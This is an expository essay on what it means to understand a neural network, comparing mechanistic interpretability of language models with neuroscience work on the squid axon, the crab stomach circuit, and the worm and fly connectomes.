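# The gap between knowing the neurons and explaining thought, in brains and in AI models

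## What it means to understand a network of neurons

A neural network is a large number of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Animals have networks of nerve cells, and the human brain has roughly 86 billion of these cells. Computers run artificial networks, in which the units and connections are numbers. A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT is an artificial network that produces text. Neuroscientists try to explain how nerve cells give rise to behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, try to explain what a trained artificial network does in terms of the computations inside it.

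The people who build a language model can inspect every number in it. They can run it repeatedly on the same sentence, record each intermediate result, change any one of them and run it again. But as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, they cannot explain in any detail why the model chose one word over another when summarising a document, or why it made a mistake on a task it usually gets right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", with a growing number of intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them. In neuroscience, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already considered an artificial network in which the experimenter knows every connection, every unit's activity,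 the learning rule and the whole training history, and it treated the question of what it would mean to understand that network as still open.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI endangers humanity, claim in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* that AI researchers know less about their models than neuroscientists know about brains. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that artificial networks are far easier to study than brains. Both claims could be true, since a network can be easy to study and still poorly understood. Neuroscience is also incomplete. Ba (2025) writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that a mechanistic theory linking neural activity to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive" after a decade of great advances in recording from brains.

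### From one artificial neuron to a language model

An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed simple function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a unit with inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and a bias of 0.1 has a total of 1 − 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so its value, called its activation, is 0.7. If the middle input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −0.3 and the activation becomes 0. This arithmetic fully describes what the unit does. The difficulty is working out what the 0.7 represents when the inputs are themselves the activations of thousands of other units.

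Modern language models arrange such units in a design called the transformer, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) outlines. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a long list of numbers, set during training, that roughly encodes what the token might mean.

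These lists pass through a stack of layers that alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from those positions in those proportions. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both sport and animals, and lose the animal part if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately and contains units much like the one described above.

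Each layer adds its output to the list it read from and passes the sum on. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. The layers' contributions are easy to track because the final list is just the starting list plus every layer's output. It also means dozens of layers write into the same few thousand numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts over.

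None of this says where the weights come from. They begin as random numbers. Training shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, and measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.1 costs 2.30; a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the error: how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step downhill:

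new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.01 and a slope of 0.4, a weight of 0.500 becomes 0.496. Training repeats this update over an enormous amount of text, for billions of weights at once. In further rounds, the developers train the model to follow instructions or to give the kinds of answers that human raters liked.

Nobody writes down how an AI model should do a sum or rhyme a couplet. This is why people in the field call such models "grown", a comparison that Amodei credits to Olah. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, much as a gardener picks the species and puts up a trellis, but the exact shape that results is hard to predict or explain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the same word in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he contrasts these models with traditional software, whose specific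 behaviours a programmer can design.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that they and their students understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights, and nobody they know can explain how the weights distinguish a cat from a dog. They argue that people can only understand what can be described briefly. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but no comparably short set exists for the board game Go. Networks trained to classify everyday photographs are hard to compress below about 100,000 parameters, which is still too many for a person to make sense of. In their view, most of a trained network is information about the world, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns hold them, and the world is too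 complicated to describe briefly. They expect the same of brains, and advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns before asking how it works.

A biological neuron is more complicated than a weighted sum. It is a living cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Other neurons release chemicals onto it at contacts called synapses, often thousands of them, and each release nudges the voltage up or down. If the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires, sending a pulse of about a millisecond down its output fibre, the axon, which causes the release of chemicals onto the next cells. Physiologists have had equations for that pulse since 1952. The artificial neuron imitates the way inputs raise or lower the voltage, but leaves out most of the timing and chemistry. It also leaves out the cell's history. Lillicrap and Kording remark that gas atoms are interchangeable, whereas each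 cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

### Marr's three levels

A complete account of a system's parts can therefore leave out what someone wanted to know. David Marr, who studied vision, gave the standard account of what is missing. He argued that fully understanding any information-processing system requires three levels of description, which can be illustrated with a cash register. The computational level describes what problem the machine solves and why. The register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the bill should not depend on the order in which the goods are rung up. The algorithmic level gives the procedure, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The implementational level describes the physical parts, such as cogs or a chip, and a person could know every cog without realising that the machine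 adds.

Psychologists study behaviour, which bears most directly on the computational level. Clever experiments can also reveal part of the algorithm. For example, if a register slows down when there are more digits to carry, that is a clue to how it adds. Neuroscientists start from the implementation and try to work upwards. Researchers in the two fields have sometimes been impatient with each other. Keller and Eisenmann recall that the early cognitive scientists thought neuroscience was premature until it was known which algorithms the neurons were carrying out.

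We know something about a language model at each of the three levels. Engineers understand the chips, the transformer is a known series of matrix multiplications, and the developers chose the objective, which is to predict the next token. But Keller and Eisenmann point out that the models show abilities that nobody manages to predict from objective, data and architecture. The middle level is where the explanation is missing. The matrix multiplications are the same whether the weights came from French novels or from chess games, so they cannot be the procedure by which the model translates a sentence or picks a move. That procedure lies in the weights, and nobody wrote it. The objective is also an incomplete explanation, because it specifies what training rewarded but not which smaller problems the model had to solve along the way.

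### From reading a signal to knowing a mechanism

How would anyone establish what the procedure is? Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare how neuroscience and interpretability have each gone about it, and find both fields stumbling at the same places. Their principles separate claims that researchers tend to run together. In rising order of strength:

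1. Researchers can read a piece of information out of some part of the system.
2. The system uses that information.
3. The part has a known role, a specific operation that it performs.
4. The roles fit together into a mechanism.
5. The mechanism holds across conditions, such as other tasks or another training run.

Hu and colleagues describe a recursive logic rather than a fixed sequence. A study may start at any point, and a later finding can send researchers back to revise an earlier one. Putting the claims in order is still useful, because people often mistakenly treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

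Researchers usually read information out of a network with a probe. They record the network's activations on many sentences, label each sentence (subject singular or plural, say), and train a simple classifier to recover the label from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy did not track how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

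Even the choice of what to count as a "part" of the network is a guess. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, researchers could still decode the details of a task from the remaining cells after excluding every cell that was individually selective for those details. Someone who looked only for such selective cells would have missed the information in the rest.

To find out whether a system uses a part, researchers can ablate it, which means removing or silencing it to see what changes. In an artificial network, this takes a line of code that sets an activation to zero or to its average value. In an animal, it takes surgery, a drug, or optogenetics, the control of genetically modified nerve cells by light. If a behaviour breaks, the part mattered to it, but this doesn't show that the part was producing the behaviour.

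Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed how badly that step can go wrong. They studied zebra finches, which learn a very regular courtship song. A small brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which the bird needs in order to sing properly. When the team silenced Nif in five birds with a drug, the birds soon sang, but their song was more like the babble of a young bird just starting to learn. Injections slightly above Nif did no harm. By ordinary standards that is a strong result, and it suggests that Nif helps to produce the song. But the team also destroyed Nif permanently in five birds, and when these started singing again two days later, their songs were close to what they had been before.

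The team found the explanation downstream of Nif, in HVC. They recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds where the lesion succeeded, HVC's background activity dropped at once and then recovered over several hours. By the second day the song had reliably returned to its old form. HVC seems to have lost excitation it normally received, and its cells then readjusted. A computer model of HVC with self-adjusting cells recovered in a similar way, which supports this reading without proving it. The silencing experiment had correctly shown that singing depended on Nif at that moment, but it would have misled anyone about Nif's role.

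Permanent lesions can also mislead. *Methods matter*, a primer on both techniques, describes two structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent loss of either one causes only a temporary deficit, because the other can take over, but loss of both causes a lasting deficit. When an animal recovers from a lesion, the damaged part may never have performed the function, or something else may now perform it, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* also notes. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised by the songbird result. He said in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) that any manipulation may show only one piece of the picture.

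Artificial networks have a similar problem. When researchers ablate attention heads (the parallel sub-units of an attention layer), later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that differs from one input to the next. Unlike cells that readjust overnight, the network's weights stay fixed and the compensation happens within a single run, so perfect access to the network does not remove the problem. Hu and colleagues argue that it helps to state beforehand which operation a part supposedly performs, and to derive from that which later quantities should change when researchers interfere with the part and which should not.

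Understanding a network also requires knowing how the roles of its parts fit together. While mice wait to make a movement, a motor area on both sides of the brain shows preparatory activity. Each side might work alone, duplicate the other or depend on it. Hu and colleagues describe how experimenters distinguished these possibilities. Briefly silencing one side disrupted its activity pattern, which recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When both sides were silenced, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Together, these results show that either side can hold the plan and that an intact side can restore the other's activity, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

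Some encouraging evidence from language models suggests that a mechanism can hold across conditions. The algorithm that a group of components carries out can stay much the same through training and across model sizes, even as different components take over the work. A list of the components would then go out of date, so the algorithm is the more stable thing to describe.

### Four questions

"Understanding" can mean any of several achievements along the way. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, lists prediction, control and explanation among the separate goals of science, and observes that a neural network is completely transparent with respect to some goals and opaque with respect to others. The goals do come apart. An exact copy of a language model predicts the original perfectly and explains nothing about it. A drug in Nif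 changes a finch's song on demand, and the experimenter may still be wrong about what Nif does. Thompson also warns against relying on the feeling of having understood, and quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, for whom the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from that of misunderstanding. It is safer to put narrower questions to each system, whether it is a crab's stomach or a language model:

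- What do researchers know about the parts and their connections?
- What behaviour can they predict from that knowledge, short of running the system and watching?
- What can they change on purpose, and does the change do what they said it would?
- What remains unexplained?

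## The squid axon and the crab stomach circuit: neurons explained by mechanism

The giant axon of the squid is probably the best-explained piece of any nervous system. The fibre can be nearly half a millimetre across, thick enough for an electrode to slide along the inside. At Plymouth in the summer of 1947, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley began the experiments behind their theory of the nerve impulse, as *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* recounts. Their 1952 paper, *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, gave equations for calculating the shape and speed of a nerve impulse.

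### The voltage clamp and the membrane equation

The inside of a resting axon is electrically negative relative to the outside, and it has more potassium and less sodium. When the voltage across the membrane changes, the membrane lets more of these ions through, which changes the voltage again. In an impulse, this happens within a few milliseconds, so it's hard to tell cause from effect.

The voltage clamp breaks this loop. The experimenter suddenly changes the voltage, and a feedback circuit supplies whatever current is needed to hold it at the new value. At a constant voltage no current goes into charging the membrane, so the supplied current equals the current the ions carry across it. To separate the currents carried by different ions, Hodgkin and Huxley compared recordings in sea water with recordings in water where choline replaced the sodium. When they made the inside of the axon less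 negative and held it there, the sodium conductance (the ease with which sodium crosses the membrane) rose quickly, then fell even though the voltage stayed constant. The potassium conductance rose more slowly and stayed high.

Their equation for the current through a patch of membrane has four terms:

I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³·h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, whose capacity to store charge is C. The other terms are the currents of potassium, sodium and a small leak of chloride and other ions. Each of these currents is a conductance multiplied by a driving force. The driving force on potassium grows as V moves away from VK, the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to cross the membrane. The constants gK and gNa are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and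 sodium. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of each maximum is available at a given moment.

Physiologists now call n, m and h gates. Each follows the same kind of rule:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here n is the fraction of potassium gates that are open. Closed gates open at rate α and open gates close at rate β, and both rates depend only on the present voltage. The potassium conductance is proportional to n⁴, so at rest, when n is 0.315, it is only about 1% of its maximum. If the clamp raises the voltage by 26 millivolts, n slightly more than doubles, climbing towards 0.728 with a time constant of 3.8 milliseconds, and the conductance rises nearly thirtyfold, to 28% of its maximum.

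The fourth power is there because the potassium conductance starts to rise only after a delay, but falls without one. Hodgkin and Huxley reproduced this by supposing that four particles must all be in position before potassium can cross. All four take a while to arrive, and the departure of any one stops the flow. A fifth or sixth power would have matched the delay better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication. Sodium can cross only when three m gates are open and an h gate has not yet shut.

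An impulse follows from these rules. A small rise in voltage opens some m gates, and sodium enters and raises the voltage further, which opens more m gates. This continues until the slower h gates shut off the sodium and the n gates let potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. For a short time afterwards, h is still low and n is still high, so the axon cannot fire again.

### Why this is more than a fit

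Hodgkin and Huxley had to guess the speed of a travelling impulse before they could calculate it. If the guess was too low or too high, the calculated voltage went to plus or minus infinity, so they adjusted the guess until the voltage returned to rest. They then used the radius, internal resistance and membrane capacity of one fibre to calculate a speed of 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the 21.2 metres per second they had measured in that fibre.

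Hodgkin and Huxley took these constants entirely from the clamp experiments, where no impulse occurs, and did not adjust them afterwards to fit the impulse. This matters because anyone can fit a curve to a recorded impulse with enough free constants. The same constants gave a threshold of about 6 millivolts, compared with about 8 in the experiment. They also reproduced an odd effect in which an axon fires when the experimenter stops a current that had been making the inside more negative. In the equations, that current shuts n gates and opens h gates, so when it stops, less potassium is leaving the axon and more sodium is ready to enter than at rest.

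The equations can also be used to predict cases nobody has recorded. For a given membrane, conduction speed varies with the square root of the axon's radius, so an axon four times as thick should conduct twice as fast. The terms correspond to things an experimenter can change separately. With little enough sodium outside the axon, the sodium current reverses direction but keeps the same time course, as the sodium term predicts.

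Hodgkin and Huxley were nevertheless cautious about what they had shown. They wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively in mind, and that equations of a very different form could probably have done as well. They did conclude that fairly simple, voltage-driven changes in permeability are enough to explain the impulse, but they did not know what in the membrane was changing. They had begun with the idea that a carrier molecule moves sodium across the membrane, and gave up that version because it implied that a large outward current would precede the inward one, and they never saw that outward current.

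*The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that none of the 1952 papers mentions ion channels, the proteins through which the ions pass, although *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* credits the 1952 model with postulating them. The main paper instead refers to "particles" and "sites", and offers them only as a possible physical interpretation. Neher and Sakmann confirmed the channels in 1976 with an electrode method called the patch clamp, and MacKinnon and his coworkers crystallised a potassium channel in 1998. The explanation had worked at the level of voltages and permeabilities for decades before anyone could see the underlying parts. It also had errors. The calculated exchange of potassium per impulse was too large, and Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain why.

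### One cortical cell as a deep network

The 1952 equations describe an isolated squid axon over short periods. According to CellML's *Hodgkin, Huxley, 1952*, almost all later models of ionic currents in excitable tissue, including heart muscle, take the same form. Physiologists can therefore model a whole nerve cell by dividing it into small compartments and giving each one its own set of these equations.

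A pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, receives thousands of synapses on branches called dendrites. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) write that compartment models of such cells reproduce nearly everything experimenters see, but that extracting a general principle for how inputs become output pulses is daunting. So they asked how large an artificial network must be to imitate one of these cells.

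They first tried the method on a textbook simplification of a neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total decay and fires at a threshold. When this neuron had 100 synapses, an artificial network with a single hidden unit was enough to predict its output, and they could read the rate of decay from the network's weights. Then they took a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 12 types of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. They gave it random input and trained networks to predict its voltage and whether it fired in each millisecond.

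Matching the cell well took a network of seven layers with 128 units each. The network accounted for 94.6% of the variance in voltage. For firing, it scored 0.991 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, the network gave the first a higher probability of firing about 99% of the time. The score doesn't measure the percentage of pulses the network placed correctly.

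Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) reports that Beniaguev and colleagues used a network of five to eight layers, with about 1,000 artificial neurons, to imitate one biological neuron. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, gives 600 to 900 artificial neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, since a much smaller network might do the job if training could find it. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that performance nearly levels off at four layers, and counts 9.2 million trainable parameters in the seven-layer version. The network also imitated a simulated rat cell rather than a living one. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that models of human pyramidal cells are harder to imitate than rat models at the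 same network size.

Replacing thousands of equations with millions of weights makes the simulation several orders of magnitude faster, but does not by itself explain the cell. Some synapses use a receptor called NMDA, which passes more current when the voltage around it is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on neighbouring inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues found the explanation by removing the NMDA current from the simulated cell, after which a network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched it just as well.

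They also trained a network on a single dendritic branch with nine synapses. Four hidden units were enough, and the team could interpret all four. One responded most when the inputs arrived in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. This gives an intelligible description of a small piece of the cell, but nobody has yet given one for the whole cell.

### The circuit that runs a lobster's stomach

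The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* reports 26 neurons in the crab, about a third of which belong to the core of the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm. This rhythm repeats about once a second. Researchers can identify each neuron by the muscle it serves. They worked out the connections by recording from inside the cells and removing cells from the circuit.

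The circuit's core has a pacemaker of three electrically coupled cells that fire in bursts on their own. Each burst inhibits two groups of follower cells, LP and PY, which rebound and fire when the inhibition ends. LP rebounds sooner, largely because the pacemaker inhibits it through a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one, while PY receives weak fast inhibition and strong slow inhibition. The cells therefore fire in a repeating sequence of pacemaker, LP, PY. This is a good mechanistic explanation because it explains what each cell does and why they fire in that order.

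Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set the strengths of the parts for this to work. They reduced the core to three model cells, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY, joined by seven synapses. Each cell had eight membrane currents and came in five or six versions that behaved like the real cell in isolation, giving 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of cells. Each synapse could take five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage nearly fixed, giving 135,000 combinations of synapses. They simulated every pairing of the two, 20,250,000 circuits, over several months.

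About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test, which required 15 timing measurements to fall within the range they had recorded from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. These still included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses still covered the full range of strengths. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which had to be weak in nearly every case and is also weak in the animal. Two of the successful circuits produced almost the same rhythm, although every conductance the team compared differed at least threefold between them.

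Conversely, circuits with identical synaptic strengths but different cells produced very different activity. In one, the pacemaker was silent, while in another the cells burst in the normal order. Even a wiring diagram that included the strength of every synapse would therefore not be enough to determine what this circuit does.

Most of the simulated circuits failed, so the parts do matter, but in combination. The usual practice of measuring one property in many animals and taking the average can therefore mislead. Suppose a circuit works when the product of two strengths is 9 and fails otherwise. An animal with strengths of 1 and 9 has a working circuit, as does one with 9 and 1, but a circuit built from their averages, 5 and 5, has a product of 25 and fails. To predict the rhythm from the parts, a researcher would need all the relevant measurements from the same animal. Working backwards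 is even harder, because a researcher can't tell from the rhythm which of the many workable settings the animal has. Nor can a researcher learn much about what a synapse is for by measuring its strength alone.

It is less certain how much of this freedom living animals use. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same identified cell had severalfold different conductances in different animals, so some of the variation is real. But their model left out two cell types and had to work under only one condition. A real ganglion also has to keep working when exposed to chemicals that alter its cells and synapses, and the team acknowledged that this could narrow the options. Later modelling studies have mostly kept the many-solutions result and examined which changes a circuit can tolerate. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*,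 for example, started from 100 parameter sets with similar output, and its title gives the finding. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method that estimates the whole range of settings for 31 parameters that are consistent with a recording, instead of a single best setting.

The account of a pacemaker and rebounding followers survives all this, because it describes how the parts relate and doesn't depend on exact values.

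### One unit against another

Researchers know the formula for an artificial neuron exactly because people wrote it. Hodgkin and Huxley had to infer their equations from recordings, and their prediction for the speed of the nerve impulse was still off by about a tenth. Researchers can also read every weight in an artificial network, so they don't need to average the weights of two networks that do the same task differently.

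AI researchers know more about a single unit in their models than neuroscientists know about a single neuron. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI systems are still less well understood than brains, AI researchers must be behind in understanding what the activations represent and how thousands of units produce an answer together.

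## The worm and the fly: complete wiring diagrams and what they predict

A good wiring diagram of the about thirty neurons in the crab's stomach was enough to explain why they fire in order, but not to predict their exact rhythm. Biologists now have wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for whole nervous systems. To make one, they cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each with an electron microscope and trace every cell from one image to the next. The finished map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses.

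A wiring diagram resembles the weights of an artificial network but contains less information. Researchers can't tell from a synapse count whether a connection excites or inhibits, how strong each synapse is, or how fast it acts. They have to measure these separately or guess them.

### Four decades with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons in its usual hermaphrodite form. Every individual has the same ones, so researchers have named each neuron and can combine results from many worms. John White and three colleagues published the first wiring diagram in 1986, but it wasn't quite complete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, which some researchers had filled by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of others.

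Since then, biologists have traced the wiring of more individual worms and mapped the chemical signals their neurons use. Wang, Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites*, catalogued the neurons' transmitters. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped a second, "wireless" network of neuropeptide signals. These small molecules can drift through the fluid between cells, so a neuron can affect another it doesn't touch.

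The most direct test of the wiring diagram came from Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons could be switched on by light and glowed more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a laser at one neuron in the head and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

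For comparison, the team used the anatomy to simulate the same experiment. They took the strength of each connection from the synapse counts and its sign from the genes the neurons express. The simulation followed signals along every route through the network, since one neuron can affect another through intermediaries.

The anatomy partly predicted the responses. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But many pairs with a direct synapse showed no effect, and some pairs with almost no predicted response had a large measured one. Across all pairs, the simulation's R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate.

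One possible reason is that the signs and strengths of the connections were wrong. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY through neuropeptides. So Randi and colleagues let a fitting procedure choose the signs and strengths that best matched their measurements, without adding connections to the map. The fit improved but was still poor, which means that under the assumptions of their simulation, no choice of signs and strengths would have made the wiring diagram predict the measurements well.

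The researchers then looked for signals that bypass the wiring, using mutant worms with impaired release of neuropeptides and some other transmitters outside synapses. The neuron RID has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, but in normal worms three types of neuron responded strongly to it, although the wiring predicted they would not. In the mutants, these responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, and their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs.

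The anatomy predicted responses poorly even in the mutants, so signals outside synapses aren't the whole explanation. The simulation may have the wrong timing or treat the cells too simply. The responses also varied between trials, sometimes in sign, so a single fixed number per connection may not be enough. The experiment was also limited because the worms were held still and the genetic changes had slowed the strain, which crawled at about a fifth of the normal speed when off the drug that switched on the light-sensitive proteins.

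The measured map of how neurons affect one another predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than the anatomy did. The team could learn these effects only by stimulating the neurons.

Simulations of the worm are still partial. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Without a stimulus, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement. A referee of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 preprint that reuses the worm's connectome, called earlier attempts to model the worm's nervous system and behaviour "largely unsatisfying".

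### A fly's brain as simple spiking units

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published the connectome of a female fly's brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that it contains 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections, excluding the weakest connections. Each connection can include many synapses. Software traced the cells, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the first version, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.

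Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier release of this map into a working simulation. They gave all 127,400 neurons the same simple rule. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts back to −52 millivolts when it receives no input. If input raises the voltage to −45, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Between pulses, the voltage v follows

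dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

where V_rest is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the input, which fades within several milliseconds. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it connects to jumps by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. The jump is upwards if the sending neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory, which software had predicted from the microscope images. With these numbers, roughly 160 excitatory synapses have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

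The team adjusted only one constant, the value of 0.275, and took the others from earlier experiments and models. The simulation has no ion channels or dendrites, and each cell is close to the textbook neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues could imitate with a single artificial unit. The whole simulated brain is silent unless someone stimulates some of its neurons.

Shiu and colleagues first tested their simulation on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the team switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, MN9 fired. To check whether this depended on the fly's actual wiring, they randomly shuffled the connection strengths and repeated the test. MN9 responded in every run with the original wiring, but in only one of 100 shuffled versions.

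In the simulation, they then stimulated the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time to see which could make MN9 fire, and silenced each in turn to see which ones MN9 depended on. They found 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can trigger MN9, 14 of which also seemed to be needed. Earlier experiments on living flies had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger MN9. In the simulation, all ten responded to sugar and eight made MN9 fire. Of the five that living flies need to respond normally to sugar, three passed the team's threshold for being needed.

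In a broader test, the team used light to activate 106 cell types in living flies. The simulation had predicted that 11 of them would extend the proboscis, and 10 did. Four others also did, which the simulation had missed. Its predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but most types have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%. The more impressive result is that the simulation identified 10 of the 14 effective types with one false alarm. This result depended somewhat on the firing rate the team set for the simulated cells, and a higher rate produced five more false alarms.

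Across 164 predictions of all kinds, 91% agreed with experiment. Without the 106-type screen, the figure was 84%.

Some of these predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, activating these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to block the response to strong sugar, while activating bitter-sensing neurons did block it. In living flies, too, activating either group suppressed the response to weak sugar, but only the bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to a solution twenty times as strong.

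Grooming is an even better example of what a simulation adds to a map. Flies clean their antennae when sensory neurons there detect a disturbance. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to a cell called aBN1, JO-CE through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78. In the simulation only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1, and recordings from flies confirmed this, although someone reading the map would expect both groups to activate it. The team found three neurons, probably inhibitory, that JO-F also excites and that connect to aBN1. When they silenced these neurons in the simulation, JO-F could activate aBN1. If the same holds in the animal, which nobody had tested when the paper appeared, this inhibition explains why JO-F's direct connection has so little effect.

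The simulation's failures also have plausible explanations. A cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis in living flies but not in the simulation. Phantom probably inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which releases the cells that drive MN9. The simulated brain starts out silent, so it has no inhibition to release. The simulation also failed on a cell type called Usnea, probably because Usnea depends on neuropeptides. When the team disrupted a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea, the flies behaved as if the cell type had been silenced.

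Anatomy worked much better in the fly than in the worm partly because the tests were different. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a cell would respond or a behaviour would occur, in two pathways that run from known sensory neurons to known outputs. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could measure. A fly simulation might also predict response sizes badly, and Shiu and colleagues warn that their model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. They cite the worm atlas as evidence that the model would fail on circuits with a lot of signalling outside synapses.

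### Adding a task to the wiring

Researchers can also estimate the missing numbers by looking for values that would let the circuit perform its function. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built an artificial network with the fly's wiring, covering 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons, and trained it on a motion task. According to a summary by the company Eon Systems, combining the wiring and the task let them predict neural activity across the motion system.

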